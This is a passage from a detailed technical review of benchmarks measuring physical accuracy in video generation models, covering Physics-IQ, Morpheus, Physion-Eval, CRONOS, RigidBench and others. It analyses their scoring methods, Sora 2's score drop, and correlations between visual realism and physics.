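The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of models that two lists put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Six models form 15 pairs, of which 11 keep their order and 4 reverse it, so τ is 7/15, or about 0.47. The audit gives 0.46 and describes the changes as substantial. But all four reversals are within the top three or within the bottom three. Grok, HunyuanVideo and Wan are the top three on both lists, and Cosmos3-Nano, Sora 2 and P-Video are the bottom three. Some of the reversals are too small to mean much. For example, Sora 2 beats P-Video by 1.2 points on Verified, but P-Video's score has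 a standard deviation of 1.8 between runs. The original benchmark could therefore separate strong models from weak ones in this group, but not rank models that were close together.

### Sora 2 between October 2025 and April 2026

Rädsch and colleagues had one complete set of Sora 2 clips from October 2025, shortly after the model's release, and it scored 42.8 with the original prompts, footage and formula. A set from December scored 13.5, and the four sets from April 2026 averaged 12.7. Chance can't explain a drop of 30 points when the April sets vary by less than one point. The October score is higher than any other model's in the trial. Even with the cleaned footage and the new formula, the October clips score 40.6, so a model listed as Sora 2 could rank near the top or the bottom of the table, depending on when its clips were generated.

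The audit confirms the drop but does not establish its cause. OpenAI runs Sora 2 on its own servers, so it could have changed the model, or any software that processes prompts, without changing the name. The clips' MSE exceeded that of the second takes by 0.005 in October and by 0.043 in April. If the affected pixels are wrong by half the brightness range, an excess of 0.043 means that about 17% of the picture is wrong in an average frame. A moving camera can produce an error of that size because it shifts the whole background, while a misplaced ball affects too little of the picture. The researchers report unwanted camera motion in the Sora 2 clips made with the original prompts, and say that the new prompts reduced it substantially.

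Much of the April score of 12.7 therefore reflects something other than physics. With the new prompts, the same model scored 25.3, recovering 12.6 of the 30.1 points lost since October. But the higher score is not a clean measure of physics either, because the camera was probably still moving in many clips. The model's excess MSE was still 0.025, compared with 0.006 to 0.012 for the other five models with the same kind of prompts. These figures are not enough to calculate what Sora 2 would score with a fixed camera. Scoring only the clips in which the background stays still would be one way to find out, but the audit does not report those scores.

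For the other models, the new prompts changed the score by between −1.9 and +6.1 points, so wording explains much less of the gap between their scores and 100. Sora 2 is an extreme case, but it is relevant to the original study, where the first Sora also came last and also moved the camera against instructions. This failure matters because a generator used as a simulator needs to follow such instructions, but it doesn't show whether the objects in those clips moved correctly.

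### The leaderboards in September 2026

The original and corrected benchmarks have separate leaderboards. The leaderboard for the original is in Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* code repository. Its top entry in late 2025 was Magi-1, an open model, with a score of 62.6. For that score, Magi-1 generated clips starting from several frames of video, and V-JEPA 2 was used to select among the clips. Without this selection, Magi-1 scored 56.0 from several frames and 30.2 from a single frame.

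*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), by researchers at Yonsei University and Microsoft Research Asia, reproduces Verified scores, citing the leaderboard as of 23 September 2026. The table lists its unmodified models. The image-to-video scores and Magi-1's multiframe score are published results. The other multiframe scores come from the researchers' own runs.

| Model | Verified score, image-to-video | Verified score, multiframe | Prompt expanded by a language model |
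|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 | yes |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 | no |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 | 46.5 | yes |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | – | no |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | – | no |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | 32.7 | 33.3 | yes |
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 32.2 | – | no |
| CogVideoX-5B | 31.8 | – | no |
| Kandinsky-WM 1.0 | 30.8 | – | no |
| Magi-1 | 30.2 | 48.4 | no |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | 27.7 | – | no |
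| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – | no |
| P-Video | 25.3 | – | no |

No model in the table scores even half as high as a second take would. Magi-1's multiframe score is 56.0 on the original benchmark and 48.4 on Verified, which could look like a decline if the two lists were mixed. Its image-to-video score is 30.2 on both. The paper's modified version of Cosmos 3 Nano, a training experiment, scores 43.6 from one frame, just above Cosmos 3 Super. The table includes no models from Google or Runway, whose generators do well in preference rankings, so it does not show how the models that viewers like best handle physics.

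The top entry raises a problem that the audit's prompt standard was meant to prevent. In the expanded-prompt setting of *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, the language model Claude Opus 5 receives the starting frame and the original description and writes a much longer prompt for the video model. In one experiment, where a pump inflates a balloon, the original description mentions only that air is entering the balloon. The expanded prompt describes the clip second by second, from the stretching of the rubber to the last second, when the balloon is "still growing and still intact as the pump keeps running". Claude has predicted the outcome, including that the balloon doesn't burst, and the video model only has to illustrate it. As with Veo 3's rewritten prompts, a good score is then weak evidence of how much physics the video model itself has learned.

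How much prompt expansion helps is uncertain. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports an average of 30.2 for Cosmos 3 Nano from one frame without expansion, while the published score with expansion is 37.3. The denoising settings also differed, so the longer prompts may not account for all 7 points. When Rädsch and colleagues had a different Claude model expand their new prompts for Cosmos 3 Nano, the score rose by only about 1 point.

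Even without expanded prompts, it is hard to tell whether this family of models learned its physics from language or from video. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report, each model combines a "Reasoner", trained to predict text, with a "Generator", trained to remove noise from video. The Generator can access the Reasoner's internal activations while it produces a clip. Knowledge that a magnet attracts a wrench could therefore come from text, video or both, and the Physics-IQ score would be the same in each case.

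### One filmed outcome, several lawful futures

Physics-IQ compares a generated clip with one filmed outcome, but several outcomes are often possible from the same still frame. The tennis ball in the pipe could stop short of the duck, nudge it or knock it over, depending on its speed. All three are physically possible, but only one matches the footage. Rädsch and colleagues' corrections don't remove this problem, although a more informative prompt reduces the number of possible outcomes.

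The original benchmark can give the same score to a model that always obeys physical law and a model that always creates a ball from nothing. Suppose a frame shows a ball that is equally likely to roll left or right, along paths that don't overlap. A model with perfect physics that picks a direction at random matches the footage completely half the time and not at all the other half, so its average IoU is 0.5. Another model always shows two balls, one rolling each way. One of them matches the filmed ball and the other doubles the area of movement, so the IoU is 0.5 in every clip, whether spatial, spatiotemporal or weighted. The average MSE is also the same, because a wrong guess makes two patches of the picture wrong half the time, while an extra ball makes one patch wrong every time. Verified uses the same three IoU measures for three quarters of its score, so most of the problem remains.

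Filming every experiment twice helps less with this problem than it seems to, because the second take repeats the speeds of the first. For the tennis ball, the two takes may agree almost perfectly, which sets a very strict standard for a model that has to guess the speed. The Verified score now sets this standard separately for each clip. That is fairer to chaotic experiments, but each standard rests on a single repetition, and two splashes may happen to look unusually alike or different.

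Giving a model several frames is a better remedy. On Verified, the extra frames raise Magi-1's score by 18 points, Cosmos 3 Nano's by 9 and Cosmos 3 Super's by 5, but lower MiniMax H3's by 2. Missing information about motion could therefore account for a large part of Magi-1's low image-to-video score. However, the gain may also partly reflect more training on one kind of input than on the other. Even the best multiframe score in the table, 48.4, is less than half the score of a second take.

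Some of that distance may still come from outcomes that physics and the opening frames don't determine. Even several frames don't show how heavy the duck is or how much friction the table has. If the ball is still inside the pipe when the opening ends, they don't show its speed either. Where a person operates the grabber, that person chooses when to release the object, so a model that drops it half a second late will have a poor spatiotemporal IoU even if its physics is flawless.

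Rädsch and colleagues checked whether clearer prompts reduced the spread between a model's repeated runs and found no reduction. A reduction might be expected if prompts that left outcomes open had a large effect. They suspect that the original prompts left so much open that models rarely produced the intended event by luck. Their test is also rather insensitive, because it compares averages over 198 clips, in which lucky and unlucky guesses mostly cancel out.

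A single reference video is most informative when the frame and prompt leave only one reasonable outcome, as in the paired domino experiments, or when a generated clip shows something that no starting speed could produce. In the second case, the reference is hardly needed, because a viewer can reject a candle that appears from nowhere without knowing how the real experiment ended.

### Visual realism on the corrected benchmark

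Rädsch and colleagues report no test of whether people or a language model could distinguish their six models' clips from the real footage, so the dissociation between visual realism and physical correctness has not been retested on the corrected benchmark. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* provides the closest substitute, though it covers only four unmodified generators, compared with the original eight models. It gives each generator a Verified score and, on a different set of prompts, an automatic judge's rating of frame and motion quality.

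The audit nevertheless makes the original correlation of −0.46 less reliable, because it depends heavily on the first Sora's score. If better prompts had raised that score by 12.6 points, as they did for Sora 2, and the other seven scores had stayed the same, the correlation would have been about +0.23. The other models' scores would probably have changed a little too, and with eight models neither correlation is reliably different from zero. But the sign of the correlation could depend on how the researchers worded their request for a fixed camera.

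A retest would also have to account for the MSE's larger role in the Verified score. A quarter of the score now depends on matching the footage pixel by pixel, and a model that gets lighting and colour right will tend to do well on this part and also to look more real. The combined score could therefore correlate positively with realism even if realism were unrelated to how well a model predicts motion. Researchers could avoid this by comparing realism with the three IoU measures alone, on clips in which the camera stays still.

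## Filmed events checked against equations and by expert viewers

Physics-IQ compares each generated video with a recording of a real event, so a video can lose most of its points because a ball rolls faster than the filmed one, even if the motion breaks no physical law. Three newer tests allow a video to differ from any single recording. Morpheus checks the motion against an equation, Physion-Eval relies on trained viewers, and CRONOS accepts any of several outcomes. If video generators still do badly on all three, the single reference is unlikely to be the main reason for their low scores on Physics-IQ.

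### Turning a clip into a trajectory

Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, built Morpheus from about 130 recordings of nine laboratory experiments. In these experiments, objects fall, fly, bounce, roll or slide; two metal balls collide; a weight bobs on a spring; and a single and a double pendulum swing. The researchers varied the starting conditions, such as the angle at which a mechanical device released the pendulum. They gave each generator a text prompt and one or more frames of a recording.

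An equation of motion applies to an object's position, so the scoring program first has to find the object. A segmentation model marks it in every frame, and the program uses the centre of the marked area as its position. The program then calculates velocity and acceleration from the changes in position between frames and smooths the results. This method requires a fixed camera and an object that stays at a constant distance from it, because the program measures only movement across the picture.

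The program discards a clip and scores it zero if the object vanishes, the number of objects changes, or hardly anything moves. The movement rule is necessary because a ball that hangs motionless in the air has constant energy and would otherwise get full marks for conserving it.

Each remaining clip gets two scores. For the dynamical score, the program trains a physics-informed neural network, a small network that takes a time and returns a position. Its loss is L_data + λL_physics. The first term measures the distance between the network's curve and the tracked positions, and the second measures how far the curve departs from the equation of motion. A curve can satisfy both terms only if the tracked motion follows that equation. Otherwise, training leaves a gap between the curve and the tracked positions. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared gap to the variance of the tracked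 positions, with a minimum of 0. The method doesn't require the object's starting speed, so a fast throw and a slow throw can both score close to 1.

The physical invariance score measures how constant certain quantities stay, such as energy, the period of a swing or the length of a pendulum. It equals 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the quantity's average over time and σ is its standard deviation.

### A pendulum that gains energy

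Let θ be the angle of a pendulum from the vertical and l its length. Without friction, its equation of motion is

θ̈ + (g/l) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and each dot stands for a rate of change over time. Multiplying by l²θ̇ and integrating shows that the energy per unit of mass, ½l²θ̇² + gl(1 − cos θ), stays constant. Friction adds a term (b/m)θ̇ to the equation, where m is the mass and b the strength of the damping. The energy then changes at the rate −bl²θ̇², which is never positive. A pendulum that nobody pushes can therefore lose energy but never gain it.

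Suppose a generated pendulum starts at rest at 30°, and halfway through the clip its swings begin to reach 32°. Few viewers would notice the two-degree change. The ball stops for an instant at the end of each swing, so its energy is proportional to 1 − cos θ, which means the energy has risen by 13% with no source.

Morpheus would hardly detect it either. Over the whole clip, σ/μ for the energy is about 0.063, which gives an invariance score of 0.94. Real footage scores 0.90 or more, so the violation can't be distinguished from ordinary measurement error. The program also normally counts only the steadiest quarter of a trajectory, to avoid noisy moments such as a bounce, and any quarter from before the change would score 1. The formula also treats a gain in energy the same as a loss, although friction can explain only the loss.

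The dynamical score is just as lenient. A frictionless pendulum swings equally far every time, so the best-fitting curve is a compromise that reaches about 31°. It misses the swings by about one part in 31, which is a thousandth of the variance once squared, so the score is 0.999. Even if the swings grew to 40°, which takes 75% more energy, the score would fall by only a few hundredths. In an example from Tragoudaras and colleagues, the curve fits a generated double pendulum 50 times worse than a real one, but the error is 0.05, so the score is still 0.95. A low average on Morpheus therefore indicates gross failures rather than slight violations of conservation.

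### What the generators scored

The averages are low. Real footage reaches dynamical scores of 0.96 to 0.99, and the program discards none of it. The best generator, Wan 2.1 with the first and last frames as input, has a total score of 0.66. The table gives the total scores from a stricter run that counts the whole trajectory instead of its best quarter. This typically lowers the scores by 0.05 to 0.10.

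| Model | One frame | Several frames | First and last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 0.50 | – | – |
| Veo 3 Fast | 0.42 | – | – |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 0.41 | 0.51 | – |
| Veo 3 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Wan 2.1 | 0.38 | – | 0.59 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | – |
| PyramidalFlow | 0.30 | 0.41 | – |
| CogVideoX | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| LTX-Video | 0.23 | 0.32 | – |

The five models tested with both one input frame and several all score 0.09 to 0.13 higher with several. Morpheus accepts any speed, so a wrong guess about speed can't explain the gain. The extra frames probably help in some other way, for example by making it clear that something is moving. Wan 2.1's lead is less impressive than it looks because the model is given the last frame, which shows the outcome, and only has to fill in what happens in between.

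Discarded clips scored zero, which accounts for much of the shortfall. Wan 2.1 had 16% of its clips discarded, so the rest averaged about 0.79. PyramidalFlow and LTX-Video had more than 45% discarded, many because the object never moved. Veo 3 and Kling seldom produced motionless clips, but their objects duplicated themselves or vanished, especially in the double pendulum. These are serious physical errors, but they are separate from whether an object's motion follows Newton's equations.

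Three people also judged 65 of the clips. The filter had wrongly rejected 3 valid clips and let through 11 of the 20 that the judges considered unusable, so the published discard rates are probably too low. The prompts also made the task easier. The one for the thrown ball, for example, specifies a clear parabolic arc under Earth's gravity, which the model is supposed to work out itself.

For the 42 clips that both the filter and the judges accepted, the judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the dynamical score and −0.16 with the invariance score. The second correlation is not significantly different from zero. Tragoudaras and colleagues conclude that people can see whether motion looks right but not whether it conserves energy. The pendulum example makes this believable, but it also suggests another explanation, which is that the program may miss violations the judges saw if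 it scores only the steadiest quarter of each trajectory. High scores for real footage don't rule this out, because they show only that the program accepts lawful motion. Testing it on trajectories with known energy gains would show how well it detects unlawful motion.

Morpheus covers only mechanical events in which a program can track a solid object, so it could not score the match and the candle, spreading dye or melting ice.

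### Ninety annotators and five generators

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,486 real clips, each showing a clear physical process. The 1,734 third-person clips cover 17 kinds of event in mechanics, heat and optics. The 752 first-person clips show kitchen work from the cook's viewpoint, in five further categories such as cutting and pouring. Five generators received the first frame of each real clip and a caption, and produced 12,718 clips in total.

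The researchers recruited 90 annotators with degrees in science or engineering and gave them six training sessions. Two annotators examined each clip independently and could play it in slow motion. One of 38 senior annotators then reviewed both sets of notes and settled any differences. For each fault, the annotators recorded the time to a tenth of a second, a category, a severity from 1 to 5 and a written explanation. In one clip, for example, a piece of ice sprays water for no visible reason and then grows as it melts. The dataset contains 10,990 of these final annotations, which the researchers call reasoning traces.

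Annotators found at least one fault in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person clips.

| Model | Third-person clips with a fault | Faults per clip | First-person clips with a fault | Faults per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 1.15 | 96.4% | 1.42 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 1.21 | 96.6% | 1.23 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 1.32 | 97.5% | 1.69 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 1.32 | 83.5% | 1.56 |
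| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 1.42 | 92.0% | 1.92 |

It is hard to judge how reliable these percentages are. Zhang and colleagues monitored agreement between annotators as a quality check, but they took the fault rates from the settled annotations and reported them without a figure for how often the first two annotators disagreed. The experts also annotated only generated clips, so we can't tell how often people looking for faults would find them in real footage.

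The main result would hold even if the annotators raised many false alarms. If they caught every real fault but also reported a fault in 30% of flawless clips, the true share of faulty third-person clips would be (0.833 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 76%.

"At least one fault" is a strict criterion because a single bad moment counts against the whole clip. If a generator had an independent 20% chance of making an error in each second, 74% of its six-second clips and 93% of its twelve-second clips would contain a fault, even though the quality of the physics is the same in both. The criterion also gives a barely noticeable fault the same weight as an absurd one, although the average severity of 3.1 for third-person clips suggests that most faults were not trivial.

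Some of the faults are not strictly physical. The most common category in both kinds of clip is "temporal coherence breakdown", in which an object's texture or fine detail changes abruptly between frames. Such an object may still move correctly, so the percentages overstate how often the clips break physical laws.

### Untrained viewers and automatic judges

A separate study by Zhang and colleagues did use real clips as a control. In it, 16 untrained viewers made about 12,000 judgements of whether the behaviour in a clip looked physically realistic. Half of the clips were real, and the other half were generated clips that the researchers had selected because they contained a clear fault.

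Viewers accepted real third-person clips 25 to 37 percentage points more often than faulty ones, depending on the generator. For first-person clips, the difference was 48 to 62 points. The researchers conclude that ordinary viewers detect such faults reliably, but the third-person results do not fully support this. If viewers accepted 90% of the real clips, for example, they accepted 53% to 65% of the clips with a clear fault. Untrained viewers evidently miss many physical errors.

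Language models that accept video input did even worse. The best of the ten that Zhang and colleagues tested separated real from faulty clips by 19 points in third-person scenes and 10 in first-person scenes. Tragoudaras and colleagues found a similar weakness in VideoPhy2-AutoEval, a model trained specifically to judge physics. On its strictest measure, it passed 23.6% of their real laboratory recordings and 13.9% of the generated clips. It rejected every real throw, bounce and collision. A low pass rate from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that generated clips are wrong.

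### CRONOS and its filmed scenes

*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) also allows for more than one physically possible outcome. The researchers used a game engine to create 2,025 photorealistic videos in which an object rolls off an edge and falls, hits another object, or passes behind one and reappears. For each scene, they simulated three outcomes by changing a property that a still frame doesn't show, such as mass, elasticity or friction. They then compared the generated motion with all three and kept the best match.

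A clip succeeds only if it passes five checks and no object vanishes. The background has to stay still, the motion has to resemble one of the simulated outcomes, and the objects have to keep their appearance and their three-dimensional shape. For the fifth check, physical plausibility, a vision-language model answers ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object speeds up as it falls. The score is 1/(1 + the number of wrong answers), so one wrong answer reduces it to 0.5. The researchers set the pass marks using human ratings, which reduces but doesn't remove the concern that automatic judges are unreliable.

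Because the scenes are simulated, the researchers could change one feature at a time. For most models, moving the camera changed the quality of the clips at least as much as regenerating them from different noise. Recolouring the object usually had a smaller effect. Moving the camera doesn't change the event, so a model that had learned how objects move, regardless of viewpoint, should perform equally well from every angle.

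To test whether the results carry over to real footage, Begiristain and colleagues filmed the three events with three different objects. Seven models continued the scenes from a single frame, producing 315 clips, or 45 per model if divided equally.

| Model | Success, simulated scenes | Success, filmed scenes | Plausibility, simulated | Plausibility, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 36% | 16% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
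| Wan 2.2 | 20% | 7% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 19% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Cosmos 2.5 (2B) | 12% | 4% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 6% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 2% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Magi-1 | 2% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.41 |

The researchers say that the scores stay in similar ranges and that the gap between simulation and reality seems small. This fits the ranking, which hardly changes, and the kinds of failure, such as objects that duplicate themselves or stop for no reason. It fits the success rates less well, because they fall by more than half for every model. The plausibility scores of the two strongest models also drop, from 0.91 to about 0.6.

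A different mix of events probably doesn't explain the lower success rate on film. MiniMax H3 does best when one object passes behind another, and the simulated set contains relatively few such scenes. If all three events counted equally, its success rate on simulated scenes would be 39%, which is even further from the 16% on film. But the film result comes from only 45 clips of three objects, with seven successes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment does show that the failures are not an artefact of computer-generated starting frames.

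### What each standard can miss

The table shows the verdicts four generated clips would receive when compared with a filmed reference, checked against an equation, and judged by a viewer. The first column of verdicts assumes the motion masks of Physics-IQ, and the second assumes Morpheus.

| Generated clip | One filmed reference | Equation | Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thrown ball follows a lawful arc, but faster than in the footage | Low score | High score | Accepts it |
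| A pendulum's swings grow from 30° to 32° | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | Probably misses it |
| A candle appears as a match touches water | Some loss for the extra motion | No equation to apply | Rejects it |
| A ball moves correctly while its surface flickers | Little or no loss | High score | May report a fault |

Tragoudaras and colleagues tried to measure how heavily comparison with a filmed reference penalizes other physically valid outcomes. They used the Physics-IQ metrics to compare pairs of their own real recordings of the same kind of event. The spatiotemporal IoU was only 0.010 for throws and 0.021 for collisions. They conclude that matching against a reference rejects valid physics.

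The comparison is harsher than Physics-IQ. Second takes in Physics-IQ have the same starting conditions and average 0.535, whereas the Morpheus recordings deliberately vary the launch angle, the force of the throw and the masses of the colliding balls. Some of these differences are visible in the starting frame, so a generator should not be excused for producing a throw at a different angle. The criticism is valid for launch speed, which a still frame doesn't show.

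Scores based on a reference often agree with viewers' ratings. For *WorldBench* (2026), 50 participants rated generated clips from 1 to 10, and their ratings of the motion correlated at 0.85 with the overlap between the generated and reference objects. Comparison with a reference can evidently be a good guide to the larger failures that viewers notice, even if it is unfair to particular clips.

Scoring a video against reference footage or equations depends on accurate tracking. As *RigidBench* (2026) notes, Physics-IQ and Morpheus must recover masks or trajectories from a video before scoring it, so a tracking error can look like a physics error. This seems to be a minor problem for Morpheus. When Tragoudaras and colleagues added random noise to the trajectories of thrown balls or removed up to a fifth of the points, the total score changed by no more than 3%.

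### Whether the tests favour the same models

The tests give similar results for some models, but no generator appears in all of them. Kling 2.5 has the fewest faulty third-person clips in Physion-Eval, and its Turbo version has the best single-frame score on Morpheus. Versions of Veo rank above versions of Wan in both, though only narrowly on Morpheus. Wan 2.2 goes from second worst on Physion-Eval's third-person clips to best on its first-person ones, so even a single group of annotators ranks the models differently for different kinds of footage.

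CRONOS tests only open models, six of which also have image-to-video scores on Physics-IQ Verified. MiniMax H3 and Cosmos 3 Super are the top two on the filmed scenes of CRONOS. They are also the top two of the six on Physics-IQ Verified, but in the opposite order. CogVideoX and Magi-1 are the bottom two of the six on both benchmarks. This agreement is some evidence that Physics-IQ separates strong models from weak ones for reasons other than accepting only one outcome as correct.

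The two tests disagree most clearly about Sora 2. It scores below Wan 2.2 on Physics-IQ Verified, but Zhang and colleagues' annotators found fewer faulty third-person clips from it than from Wan 2.2. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, and the scenes were different. Sora 2's unwanted camera movement also probably affected its Physics-IQ Verified score more than the annotators' judgments, because a viewer can follow a falling object even if the camera moves.

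## Whether better-looking models are also more physically accurate

Physics-IQ found a correlation of −0.46 between visual realism and physical accuracy across eight models, but the interval ran from −0.88 to 0.36, which left the question open. Five later tests also score each model separately on looks and physics, but unlike Physics-IQ, none compares the generated motion with a filmed continuation.

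*RigidBench* uses simulated, computer-rendered scenes. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses written prompts and, for image-to-video, starting images made by another AI model. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives models an image and an instruction, with no filmed outcome. The other two tests start from real footage. *PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes of driving, robots, factory work and everyday life. For *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) filmed pairs of moving objects, then edited the first frames to remove the experimenter and the equipment, and sometimes changed the background.

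In the table, a positive correlation means that better-looking models tend to be more physically accurate. RigidBench reports its own correlation, and the others are calculated from the average scores published for each model.

| Test | Measure of looks | Measure of physics | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RigidBench | Likeness of whole frames to the simulated clip (SSIM) | Error in each object's 3D path | 8 | −0.89 |
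| Principia | VBench, around 0.8 for every model | Whether two objects' motions have the right relation, 0.15 to 0.42 | 6 | Not reported |
| PVBench, text-to-video | Seven perceptual measures | 25 physical measures | 6 | 0.29 |
| PAI-Bench | Eight VBench measures | A language model's answers to questions about the clip | 15 | 0.62 |
| PVBench, image-to-video | Seven perceptual measures | 25 physical measures | 6 | 0.73 |
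| WorldReasonBench | A rating that combines reasoning, consistency and aesthetics | A language model's answers to questions about the clip | 11 | 0.99 |

The correlations cover almost the whole possible range. Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as looking good.

### Likeness to a reference clip

RigidBench has five tasks: an object falls, an object bounces, an object drops onto a cluster of others, two objects roll down facing ramps and collide, and a rolling object strikes a row of three. The model generates a clip from the first frame and a short description. A scoring program tracks each object in the clip, estimates its depth, and compares its 3D path with the simulated one.

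SSIM compares whole frames with the simulated clip, so it measures similarity to that clip, not whether a video looks like real footage. It can also score a physically wrong video above a correct one, because a ball that hangs in the air instead of falling changes far less of the picture than a small camera movement does.

The correlation of −0.89 depends heavily on two closely related models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and its Fast version. They have the smallest path errors and by far the lowest SSIM (0.735 and 0.722, compared with 0.879 to 0.925 for the other six models). Once the program has removed any uniform camera movement, their backgrounds deform less than those of most other models, so a slow pan or zoom could explain the low SSIM, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. Without the two Seedance models, the correlation is −0.49, which chance could easily produce with six models.

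Mistakes in the estimated depth probably also inflate the 3D scores. Each score is the error divided by the distance the objects should travel, so an object that never fell would score about 1 if the program recovered its position exactly. On the falling task, the eight models average between 3.8 and 5.7, several times worse than not moving at all. Some of this may come from objects that fly off. When the program measures the paths only within the picture, which requires no depth, the correlation weakens to −0.34.

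In RigidBench, the relationship reverses when appearance is measured on the objects instead of the whole frame. One measure compares small patches on each object with the matching patches in the simulated clip, to check whether an apple, for example, still looks like the same apple. Models that preserve their objects' appearance better also tend to have smaller path errors, with a correlation of 0.79 (0.48 without the Seedance models). The appearance measure isn't fully independent of motion, because an object that turns the wrong way shows a different side.

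An earlier abstract for *RigidBench*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reported a correlation of 0.002 between path accuracy and perceptual quality across seven models and ten tasks, and called the two "essentially uncorrelated". With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. The later version, with eight models and five tasks, instead reports the correlation of −0.89 and says it describes only those eight models.

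### Quality scores that reward stillness

For PAI-Bench, Zhou and colleagues used eight measures from VBench, one of the most widely used suites for automatically scoring the quality of generated video. Two measure how similar the subject and the background stay from frame to frame, and two measure how closely they resemble the starting image. The other four cover smoothness of motion, aesthetic appeal, technical image quality and agreement with the text. A clip that only repeated its first frame would get perfect or nearly perfect scores on five of the eight.

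HunyuanVideo's clips score higher than the real source footage on subject consistency, background consistency and smoothness, and match it on overall quality, at 78.0. But their plausibility score of 77.1 is the second lowest of the 15 models, while real footage scores 89.8. Clips in which little happens would produce this combination of scores, though clips in which objects move smoothly in the wrong way could too.

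The quality scores also barely distinguish good models from each other or from real footage. All but one of the 15 models score between 75.2 and 78.0, and real footage scores 78.0.

This matters for Principia, which relies on VBench for its claim that visual quality and physical accuracy are "nearly orthogonal". All six of its models score around 0.8 on VBench. If the models hardly differ in visual quality, the data can't show whether a larger difference would go with a difference in physical accuracy.

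Principia's physics scores are more informative. Each scene contains two objects whose motions must have a fixed relation. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps must reach the bottom together. If they take times t₁ and t₂, the score is

1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂)

The comparison does not require knowing the camera's distance, the frame rate or the size of the blocks, because each affects both times equally. It is also lenient, since a clip still scores 0.67 when one block takes twice as long as the other.

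Slightly wrong timing can't explain averages of 0.15 to 0.42. Thozhiyoor and colleagues give zero to clips in which the objects don't move in the expected direction, such as a dropped ball that hovers. For collisions, they check only whether the right block moves farther. A model that moved both blocks by random distances would pass about half the time, but no model passes more than 8% of the time, so most of the collision clips must have gone wrong in a more basic way. None of the collision clips from Google's Veo 3.1 passed. The researchers' own recordings score between 0.88 and 1.00 on the same measures, so the scoring method doesn't explain the low results.

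Principia also shows that physics scores can double with little change in VBench scores. The 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 scores 0.21 on physics and the 14-billion-parameter version scores 0.42, but both score around 0.8 on VBench. Either the larger model improved mostly in physics, or it also looks better in ways that VBench doesn't measure.

The original VBench doesn't test physics. Its successor, *VBench-2.0* (2025), adds a physics category with text prompts about mechanics, heat and materials. A high VBench score can therefore mean different things depending on the version.

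### Tests on which both scores rise together

WorldReasonBench provides the clearest evidence that better-looking models also predict events better. Wu and colleagues tested five commercial systems and six open models on 436 cases. A language model answered several questions about each clip, such as what happened first and why. The reasoning score is based on how many answers were right, with extra weight on questions about sequence and cause.

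| Group | Reasoning score | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems | 32.4 to 39.8 | 50.3 to 59.4 |
| Six open models | 14.4 to 17.9 | 21.3 to 30.5 |

The commercial systems score about twice as high on both, and the two groups don't overlap on either, which suggests that looks and understanding go together across models. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* instead presents the study as more evidence that they are separate. The absolute scores support that interpretation, since even the best system gets only 39.8 out of 100 for reasoning.

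The correlation of 0.99 exaggerates the link, because reasoning makes up 40% of the quality rating, and consistency over time and aesthetics make up 30% each. But the commercial systems were almost certainly also ahead on consistency, aesthetics or both. They average 28.3 points more on the quality rating. If that lead came only from the reasoning part, they would have to be ahead on it by 28.3/0.4, or about 71 points out of 100. They are ahead by only 18 points on the separate reasoning score.

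A subtler problem is that the same language model, Qwen3.5, answered the questions and rated the quality. If it favours polished clips, both scores rise. Human judgements reduce this concern somewhat. Fifteen annotators rated the clips using the same 40/30/30 weighting, which gives more than half the weight to consistency and aesthetics. Their ranking of the models still had a rank correlation of 0.955 with the automatic reasoning score.

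Only part of the benchmark concerns physics. Its prompts also ask for a Christmas display, the next page of a calendar or the solution to a logic puzzle. The category that includes mechanics and changes of material also covers customs and public life. Commercial systems also lead in this category, scoring 35 to 55 on reasoning compared with 13 to 23 for the open models, but these scores don't measure physics alone.

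PVBench measures physics more directly. For most of its 25 physical measures, specialised vision models estimate quantities such as an object's speed, size or orientation, and a program checks whether those quantities are consistent with physical laws. The perceptual score includes a measure of motion, which should make it harder for a nearly still clip to score well.

| Model | Looks, text-to-video | Physics, text-to-video | Looks, image-to-video | Physics, image-to-video |
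|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 68.4 | 46.3 | 67.7 | 44.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 68.1 | 35.2 | 66.6 | 38.3 |
| Wan 2.1 | 63.4 | 36.8 | 59.2 | 36.7 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 58.2 | 36.3 | 48.4 | 31.2 |
| LingBot-Video | 58.0 | 36.3 | 58.1 | 42.9 |
| MiniMax H3 | 55.4 | 40.1 | 62.5 | 38.5 |

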